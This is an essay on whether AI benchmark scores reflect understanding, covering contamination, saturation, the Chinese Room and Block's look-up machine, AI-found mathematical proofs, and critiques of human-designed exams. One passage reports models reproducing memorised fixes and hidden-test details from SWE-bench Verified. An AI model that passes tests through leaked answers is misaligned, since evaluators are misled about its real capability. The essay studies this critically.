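# Do AI Benchmark Scores Reflect Understanding?

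## What a benchmark score is and what understanding could mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some of the best-known benchmarks have "understanding" in their names, such as Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a large collection of college-level multiple-choice questions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting words in enormous amounts of text. They had already passed 90% on MMLU when the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced a harder test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

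Researchers disagree about what benchmark scores establish. Some hold that broad enough success amounts to understanding. Others reply that scores can rise without any improvement in the ability they are meant to measure, that a score supports only those claims backed by further evidence, or that understanding depends on what happens inside the system. Much of this disagreement is factual, and experiments bear on it, but some of it arises because people on all sides use the words "score" and "understanding" loosely.

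### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem that defines what the system has to predict, data split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric that turns answers into a number, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The system has to name the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right on images held back from training. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

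SWE-bench Verified tests whether a language model can repair real software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem starts from a bug report that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the text of the report and the code from before the repair, and it has to change the code to fix the bug. The changed code is then run through two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second set passes both before and after a correct repair, so it catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500. The score is the percentage of those 500 that the model solves.

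The need for automatic scoring limits which questions a benchmark can include. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that followed MMLU, has 2,500 questions written by experts, and each had to have a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. This excludes questions on which competent people disagree and questions that can't be settled until someone has acted on them.

Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly. The 90% is a fact about those 500 questions, and hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions. People want to know how the model will do on the next one. In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka, the benchmark gives the empirical error of a model $f$, its average error over the $n$ items in the evaluation set:

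$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the model in the example has an empirical error of 0.10. The expected error is the average over every question that the same source could have supplied. Inferring it from the empirical error requires three conditions. The evaluation questions must have had no influence on the model. They must be independent draws from a single distribution, one pool with a stable mix of topics, wording and difficulty. There must also be enough of them, since even with 500 questions, a score of 90% has an ordinary sampling error of about two and a half points either way.

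The second condition is the one that confines a score to similar questions. A poll of one city, however well run, does not forecast the vote in another city, because nobody drew the sample there. In the same way 99.87% on MNIST predicts results on further digits collected like MNIST's. It gives no guarantee for house numbers photographed at night. These would be an out-of-distribution task, one that differs systematically from the tasks on which the system trained. A model may do well on such a task, but the held-out score is not what entitles anyone to expect it. (Whether naming MNIST digits amounts to "reading" at all is a further matter, one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability in its title.)

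Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) reports that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar. Rankings held up much better in the years when image recognition dominated the field. Researchers retrained the main systems on a deliberately different and noisier set of images, and the systems finished in the same order. Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. These models train on much of the internet, and nobody controls how much of that material resembles a given test, so a worse model may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. He recommends giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

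### Contamination and saturation

There is no sharp line between cramming and contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination breaks the condition that the evaluation questions have had no influence on the model. SWE-bench Verified, whose problems and solutions come from public code, is a well-documented case. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) over up to 15 turns per problem, varying the approach each time. Each of the three reproduced, for at least some problems, either the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem. In a separate case, GPT-5.2 solved a problem whose hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report did not call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

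The probing establishes exposure but does not measure how many points exposure added to any model's score. A second defect in the same benchmark lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected working repairs or checked for features nobody had asked for. That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem without inside knowledge of the tests might therefore have scored only around 84%, compared with the best reported score at the time of 80.9%.

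A stall of this kind is easy to confuse with saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster below that level, the paper calls it stagnation. It measures the clustering with the index $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index runs from 0 when the models are well separated to 1 when they are indistinguishable. By this index, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks examined had high or very high saturation.

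That count is less reliable than the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated, because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate it as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a test of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, this rule gives an index of about 0.93, or "very high" saturation. Using all 1,000 questions gives about 0.09, which they would class as "low". When they recalculated the index with the full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order hardly changed. They also found that older and smaller benchmarks tend to be more saturated, and that keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

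Saturation alone is not evidence for or against understanding. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if the test was a good one, many models reaching the top score may mean that they have mastered the task. But the benchmark can no longer distinguish a model that has mastered the task from one that has nearly mastered it.

### Right answers and the ability behind them

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is supposed to reveal. Performance can understate or overstate competence, and both happen on SWE-bench Verified. A system can fail a task because a faulty test rejects its working repair, or pass because it remembers the repair. It is often safer to say only that a system has a capability, meaning that it can do a certain kind of task under stated conditions, and to leave open whether it has the general ability.

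Even when a test's answers have not leaked, a model can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). Winograd schemas are sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, and their inventors thought that only common sense could resolve them. The winning program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, barely better than guessing. Five years later, language models had reached about 97% on one well-known set. But a model can work out what "it" refers to in "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster" by associating "sports car" with "fast", without representing one vehicle passing another.

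The worry that right answers may come without understanding is older than any of these tests. Its most famous statement is *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), in which the philosopher John Searle responded to programs that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he receives. His answers match a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise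 the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still would not understand a word. Defenders of the reply can respond that a process running in the man's head might understand Chinese even if the man does not. The argument depends on how far one trusts Searle's intuition, and no test score could settle it, because he assumes from the start that the room would get a perfect score.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that converses using only a stored list of conversations. Only finitely many conversations can be typed within an hour, so in principle a large team could write down every one in which the second party replies sensibly. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person but have, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", because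 programmers had thought of every clever remark beforehand. No one could build such a machine in practice, but Block needs only that it be possible in principle. If it is, then whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block rules out only this one way of producing it, and does not require machines to work as humans do. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

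*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) applies Block's point to present-day testing. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to count a machine as thinking if its conversation could pass for a person's. Konigsberg argues that benchmarks inherited Turing's rule that outputs are the only evidence that matters. The rule does less harm with people, he explains, because listeners rely on more than words. When a person claims to be in pain, listeners also know that the speaker has a nervous system, a childhood and a body like theirs, and they have no such background for a machine's answers.

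### Two systems that predict a fall

A much smaller version of Block's machine helps to sort out the disagreement. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by four researchers from cognitive science, philosophy, computer science and psychology, describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed falls and returns the entry for the given time. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION loses points because its formula ignores air resistance, so it gives 19.6 metres for any object that falls for two seconds. The entries in LOOK-UP's table include the effect of air resistance because they record actual falls.

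Two scientists accept all of these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode treats performance only as indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because it captures how distance depends on time, a relationship that is at best implicit in the table.

Running the same test again would not bring them together, because they differ over what understanding is. Chen and colleagues sort the possible answers into two main families. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. This fits the usual practice of AI testing, and it has a respectable ancestry in Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how one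 quantity depends on another. (A stronger version asks for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and affects behaviour.)

An ability-based account can rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP. For a time of 2.5 seconds, which is missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the relevant ability includes handling new cases, EQUATION does better, and we can tell this without looking inside it. The scores of 83% and 76% depended partly on which times the test included. However, it is hard to specify how broad an ability a finite run of successes reveals. EQUATION's answers for objects in a vacuum might show a grasp of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Model-based accounts have the opposite problem. They require a specification of which internal properties matter, and the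 methods for detecting those properties often rely on patterns of performance or correlation anyway.

Either account can add further requirements. One is that an ability or representation must come about through the right kind of contact with its subject. On this view, an image classifier's label "class 949" is about strawberries because its training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Philosophers disagree about whether language models meet this requirement through text alone, since the people who wrote the text had eaten strawberries, or whether a system needs senses or communicative intentions of its own. The requirement can even count in favour of LOOK-UP if its entries are actual measurements, although what it then understands may be rather narrow. Another possible requirement is experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that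 she does not yet know what love is, she means that the girl has not felt it, even if she knows the word. There is no accepted way to measure experience, and as Chen and colleagues admit, this requirement does not readily settle whether either of the two falling-object systems understands.

Their most useful distinction is that performance may constitute understanding, so that to understand is to succeed in the right range of cases, or it may be evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection. On a model-based account, a score can only be evidence, however much the benchmark improves. Even researchers who favour an ability-based account mostly use scores as evidence, because they care about a general ability and the benchmark contains only a sample of it.

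A test score can be good evidence of understanding for one kind of test-taker and not for another. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding in a law student, because people who earn such marks have usually also acquired knowledge and experience that the exam does not test directly. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored within the top 10% without any experience of legal practice. Its mark may still be evidence of something, but someone has to show what, because the reasoning that works for students does not automatically apply to a model. They also ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to name the system and the subject precisely. A model on its own, the same model with a search engine, and the model with a person guiding it step by step are three different systems, and one may understand what another does not.

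Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts. The drawback is that a sufficiently flexible critic or enthusiast can always find an account that gives the verdict they prefer. Under the framework, they must at least say which account they are using.

### Taking in a reading and acting on it

A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something and can guide what the system does. Having a representation of something is not enough for understanding it. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it represents, and supports reliable prediction.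 Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard, but in a fragmented way.

That connection is one meaning of grounding, a word that some writers reserve for links to perception and bodily action. Grounded use, more narrowly, means using information in contact with the thing it is about, so that mistakes show up in results. As described, neither the table nor Dr Decode's favourite falling-object system does this. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, both would still give answers for the Earth, because they can't use a measured fall to revise anything.

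They lack integrated use of information, in which new information changes what a system represents, and what it represents guides its answers and actions across tasks. Imagine an AI system in charge of a cold store for vaccines that spoil above 8°C. At noon a sensor reads 14°C. The system revises its record of the stock from "sound" to "warm since noon" and therefore holds back the afternoon delivery. The same revision should also change its answer when the manager asks whether there is enough usable stock for the week, and the date it sets for the next inspection.

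Now suppose the same system does each step correctly on its own but fails to connect them. It can read the temperature from a sensor display, update a record with a new reading, and hold the delivery when someone tells it that the stock is warm. It would get full marks on a benchmark that tests these skills separately. But on the day of the delivery, it reads 14°C, updates the record, and releases the delivery anyway, because the step that handles deliveries still uses that morning's plan. To find this failure, a tester would have to change the reading and check what else changes. The delivery, the answer to the manager and the inspection date should change, but the address on the delivery note should stay the same.

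## The view that broad success amounts to understanding

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that we should judge AI systems as we judge people, by what they say and which problems they can solve. They think the best language models already have general intelligence by this standard. Their topic is intelligence, but the argument also applies to understanding. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they write that when we assess other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding".

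### What the Nature comment counts as evidence

The four start from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong results within each area). A pocket calculator has great depth in one area but no breadth. They don't set a score at which general intelligence begins, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that we can recognise clear cases without one.

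In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is gold medals at scientific olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary discovery. The four hold that leading models had already reached the first two tiers. Another San Diego group had found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. Few people ever reach the top tier, so we can't count a machine's failure to reach it against the machine unless we are ready to deny general intelligence to nearly everyone.

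Most of their answers to standard objections also rely on this comparison with people. When critics object that models confidently state falsehoods, the four reply that people confidently assert false memories too. Models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Models also do not set their own goals, but the four would call an Oracle of Delphi intelligent if it answered correctly whenever someone asked, even though it would not set its own goals either.

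The replies vary in quality. In the discussion at Daily Nous, one reader pointed out that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers are unreliable, while a language model gives no comparable warning. That difference matters to anyone who relies on the answers, even though people also make mistakes. The reply about world models is weaker still. Critics say that language models lack the representations of their surroundings that understanding requires. The four respond that a system has a world model if it can answer what-if questions correctly. By that standard, EQUATION, the formula for falling objects, has a world model, but so does the table in LOOK-UP, at least for the times it lists. The critics wanted a notion that would separate the two.

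The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenged the comparison with people. In a grocery store, he wrote, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a fruit, but it would not be enough if he learned that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit. Likewise, good conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a creature that grew up and went to school, but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to converse. Maudlin does not think this is bias, because we are inferring a hidden cause from behaviour and should use everything we know about where the behaviour came from. He also raises the look-up table, as Block did.

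Maudlin is right that the evidence has to include the machine's origins. But including them does not rule out understanding, because from what we know, language models work quite differently from the tables and rulebooks philosophers imagined.

### Learned systems and the rulebook

Searle's man in the Chinese Room follows instructions that somebody else wrote. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from this picture, which was a fair description of AI in 1980. At the time, programmers wrote explicit rules, and the symbols in them were related only as the rules stated, so "mountain" was no closer to "river" than to "invoice".

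A modern network starts without any such rules. Training adjusts its numerical settings, which produces structure that no one designed. One of Kim's examples is a small network that other researchers trained to do addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It learned a method built on waves of different frequencies (a discrete Fourier transform), which appeared in neither the training examples nor the network's design. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with related meanings get similar lists. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* illustrates this with a chart of animals by deadliness and speed, on which a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model uses thousands of such dimensions. Searle had said that computers have syntax without semantics, meaning that they have rules for handling symbols but no connection to what the symbols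 mean. Nonzero answers that a map that places words with related meanings close together is a kind of semantics, and that a model that can also name the apple in front of a camera connects the word to the fruit.

Searle could reply that a trained network is still a program, and that the man in the room could in principle work through its arithmetic with pencil and paper and still know no Chinese. The contrast with a fixed rulebook is also incomplete, since a model's settings usually stay fixed while people use it. Kim accepts most of this. He grants that the formal argument may survive, and he does not claim that current models understand anything, noting that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. He argues that the room seems so obviously empty of understanding because we picture a man leafing through a book of unrelated symbols, and that anyone who applies the conclusion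 to a learned system now has to argue for it separately. That seems correct, and it is enough for people who hold this view, who only need the Chinese Room not to settle the question before they present their evidence.

### Results that nobody had written down

The best of that evidence came after the Nature comment. According to this argument, a model that only retrieves and recombines what it has read should fail on problems nobody has solved, since Block's machine would have no stored reply to them. In 2026, AI systems answered questions that no mathematician who tried them had been able to answer.

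Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. The best arrangement known before 2026, a rescaled grid, gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$. This exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement does too. In May 2026, as OpenAI (2026) reported, one of its internal models disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

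The older construction rests on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but nobody expected to matter for a problem about points in the plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have accepted it for the Annals of Mathematics "without any hesitation" had a human submitted it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Thomas Bloom was a little less surprised once he had seen the construction. The ingredients were all in the literature, as they are for most new mathematics, and the model's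 discovery was that they could be applied to this problem.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It holds that if such a map is reversible near every point, in the sense that a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, then it is reversible as a whole. In July 2026 work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to a map in three dimensions for which this fails:

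$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but the map sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Readers can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it by computer on the day of the announcement. Finding the map is harder. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, judged it highly unlikely that brute force would find it. A map of this degree has 360 coefficients to choose, and more than 1,300 coefficients of its determinant would ordinarily have to cancel.

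People later worked out why the map behaves as it does. Roughly, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different linear factors can arise in three ways, depending on which factor was the linear polynomial. The counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of this three-to-one multiplication. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI offered no explanation of its own. This makes the map weaker evidence of understanding than the unit distance proof, since a proof has to give the reasons step by step. The map rules out retrieval, but a formula alone does not show whether its finder grasped why it works.

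The third result, also a proof, concerns the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so their focusing averaged over a period is much milder than at the worst instant. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this in two dimensions in 2019. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, followed the next day. According to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关*, by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), the proof depends on a new auxiliary differential equation. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the dimension of any set that contains a unit line segment in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before, and no one knew how to extend their work to higher dimensions.

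Earlier in October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics, so luck does not explain these three successes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples.

Novelty alone doesn't establish understanding. A calculator can multiply two thirty-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, but this isn't impressive, because one short procedure produces all such answers. The argument therefore also needs breadth. Novelty rules out a stored table of answers, and breadth is supposed to rule out a single narrow procedure. There is no obvious short procedure that would let a system use number theory on a problem about dots, invent an equation for a problem about waves, and discuss either in ordinary English.

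### Whether success at proofs carries over

OpenAI calls mathematics a clear testbed because the problems are precise and a checker can verify the proofs, but these features also make success there hard to generalise to other subjects. A developer can reward a model for every proof that a checker accepts, run it many times, and discard the failures. No one can do the same with advice on whether to close a hospital ward, because the outcome takes years to appear and people still argue about it when it does. A person who is brilliant at number theory also has a great deal of ordinary competence, if only from growing up, but models develop differently. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who granted that some of their behaviour appears intelligent but asked what kind of intelligence it is, if it is not the human kind.

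OpenAI answers that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model that wasn't trained specifically for mathematics or given a special strategy for searching through proofs. It adds that the abilities to hold a long argument together and connect distant fields are also useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The first point is strong, because a proof from a specialised system would have been much weaker evidence of general ability. The second is a forecast, and results in mathematics can't confirm it. Even within mathematics, success is patchy. By Leech and colleagues' count, the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI put to the model, so it produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten. Most mathematicians would be delighted with that record, but it means that a model's success on one hard problem is a poor guide to whether it will solve the next.

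### Following rules for invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside mathematics, using much weaker models. The researchers tested the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Ordinary text is unsuitable for this test because the sentence that makes sense is usually also the likely one. So they described invented languages, without giving examples, in which the correct output would look bizarre next to normal text. They ran each task 50 times per model, using GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without the usual training to follow instructions, and Qwen with and without written reasoning.

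One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, then another after seeing a list of the rare pairs, then a story in a language made of those pairs. If merely seeing the pairs caused models to repeat them, the second and third stories would look alike. For GPT-4o, rare pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in the typical second story and 57% in the third. For Qwen with reasoning, the share rose from 2% to 63%. Only Llama's second and third stories were too similar to tell apart reliably.

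In another group, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Verbs that appear close together in English strongly tend to be related, and in the first version of the task the models often added related verbs. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, every model chose verbs that were less related to the main verbs.

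The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems, with about 15 rules to follow at once. In one task, the ending that marks the past tense in the first system marks the future in the second, so copying the endings gives the wrong tense. Another version used mostly numbers and punctuation marks, and the correct answer shared no characters with the instructions. On this version, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning occasionally produced a perfect translation.

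Zimmerman and colleagues infer that at least some models respond to what an instruction means, because surface patterns pointed away from the right answers and a search of eight large training collections found almost none of the tasks' distinctive phrases. The perfect translations are the strongest evidence. The study's other measure of translation, whether an output was closer to the answer than random strings were, is weaker because an output can pass simply by using the right sort of characters. The researchers call the results an existence proof of abstraction and explicitly do not claim human-like understanding or even reasoning.

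The same researchers warn readers against trusting benchmarks. Qwen with reasoning scores 90.9% on a corrected version of MMLU, yet it struggled with the harder translations. The researchers reject the possibility that the two kinds of test measure different abilities, because they think responding to meaning is part of most of what people call reasoning. They conclude that some benchmarks probably do not measure the abilities they are named for. This comparison is weak support for the warning, though the warning may well be right. The researchers deliberately set the tasks close to the limit of what these models could do, and the study's analysis suggests that part of the difficulty lay in handling unfamiliar strings of symbols. A person who understands a contract might also make mistakes when translating it into punctuation marks.

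The warning does raise a problem for the Nature comment, whose four authors accept that no single test is definitive and rely on evidence accumulating across many. Evidence accumulates this way only if the tests fail for different reasons. If high scores on ten benchmarks all come partly from the same familiar patterns in training data, the tenth score adds little evidence beyond the first.

### Bodies and feedback

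The comment's treatment of embodiment, the idea that general intelligence requires a body, drew the sharpest criticism at Daily Nous. The four call this idea an anthropocentric bias. They write that people would credit intelligence to an alien who spoke to us only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

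Will Conner replied that this misses why people hold the view. They think general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, not having limbs as such. Hawking, who had a body and pursued his own goals with technical help, got and adapted to such feedback throughout his life. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but then dismiss tasks involving movement as a human-centred demand. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related criticism that the four switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

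One can partly answer Story's objection by arguing that controlling an arm isn't a cognitive task, since the definition requires success only at almost all cognitive tasks. But then someone has to say in advance which tasks count, or the list can shrink whenever a model fails at something.

A better answer to Conner's objection than the one the comment gives is that feedback doesn't have to come through a body. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line is responding to its surroundings, even if those surroundings are a computer. The four mention such agents, but only to concede that they usually act when a user sets them a task. But this defence makes general intelligence depend partly on what a system does when its own actions go wrong, which a record of correct answers to set questions can't show. The Oracle of Delphi, who answers every visitor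 correctly and never hears what became of them, would no longer qualify as generally intelligent.

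## The view that a high score can come without competence

Sceptics think a right answer from a machine is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person. This challenges the case for understanding, which depends on judging AI systems as we judge people. Sceptics give three reasons. Tests written for people rely on human limits that machines don't share. Skill at a task can come from heavy practice on that task, with little ability to learn anything else. And a system that learns from text may never connect its words to the things they name. Each reason could be true even if the others were false. For instance, an exam designed for machines would deal with the first objection, but it wouldn't help a system connect the word "bear" to bears.

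### Tests built for people

According to an article in Communications of the ACM, examiners build a large bank of questions, give them to a sample of students, and use a method called item response theory to measure how well each question separates stronger students from weaker ones. They keep the questions that do this well and discard the others. Suppose the law students who know an obscure filing deadline are mostly the ones who have read their cases carefully and could advise a client. A question about the deadline is then worth keeping, even if nobody cares much about the deadline. But a model may answer correctly only because the deadline appears in its training text, and its answer is then no evidence that it could advise anyone.

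Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, writes that examiners can usually assume that a human candidate has not memorised vast amounts of text related to the questions, and that a candidate who answers one question correctly could also answer a very similar one. A business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question, but when Mitchell wrote a new question that tested the same concept in different words, ChatGPT's answer was incoherent.

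GPT-4's results on coding problems also gave direct evidence of memorisation. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports that Horace He found GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and in the blog's own tests it regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September that year but none published after 12 September.

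The argument also applies to questions that haven't leaked. OpenAI seems to have used a new bar exam, for example. AI Snake Oil treats memorisation as a matter of degree, since a model that has never seen a question has still seen many like it and can answer it with shallower reasoning. Bar exam questions also resemble one another more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so practice on them may improve a model's score much more than its ability to do that work. Similarly, coaching people for IQ tests raises their scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they do on other tasks, according to research cited in Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025).

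Fodor objects more broadly that researchers assume a task that requires intelligence in a person also requires it in a machine. Machines have played chess and Go, won quiz shows and proved theorems by methods that few people would call intelligent. He sees a sign of the same thing in results on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Experts scored 65% and non-experts with internet access scored 34%, while guessing would give 25%. Experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones, but language models scored about the same on both groups of questions. Fodor suspects that the models rely on superficial patterns. That is possible, but the two groups might also be equally easy for a competent system that had read every textbook, so the result shows only that different questions are hard for models and for people.

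GPT-4's place in the top 10% on the bar exam was inflated. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports an analysis by Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, that put GPT-4 near the 60th percentile of first-time test takers overall and around the 40th on the essays. GPT-4 still passed. *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity* reports that results in law have improved a great deal since. In January 2023, ChatGPT averaged a C+ on four real final exams in Minnesota. Law professors in Maryland later gave their own finals to OpenAI's o3, which got five grades in the A range and three in the B range. Their 2026 follow-up found grades levelling off in the A range.

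These grades show that models do well on more than one kind of legal exam. They don't refute the argument about borrowed tests, because that argument doesn't imply that models will get bad marks. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, an article in the bar examiners' magazine, Oranje was surprised and disappointed that GPT-4 did not get everything right.

The argument is strong, but it only removes the usual reason for inferring legal ability from a bar exam mark. It leaves open whether the model has that ability. Researchers can investigate part of that question. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* proposes looking for questions that work differently for chatbots and human learners, using a method that test designers developed to check whether a question is fair to different groups of students.

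### Skill that comes from more data

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring new skills across some range of tasks. Even a better exam would not measure this if it tested only skill. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new situations differ from those it has met (generalisation difficulty). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

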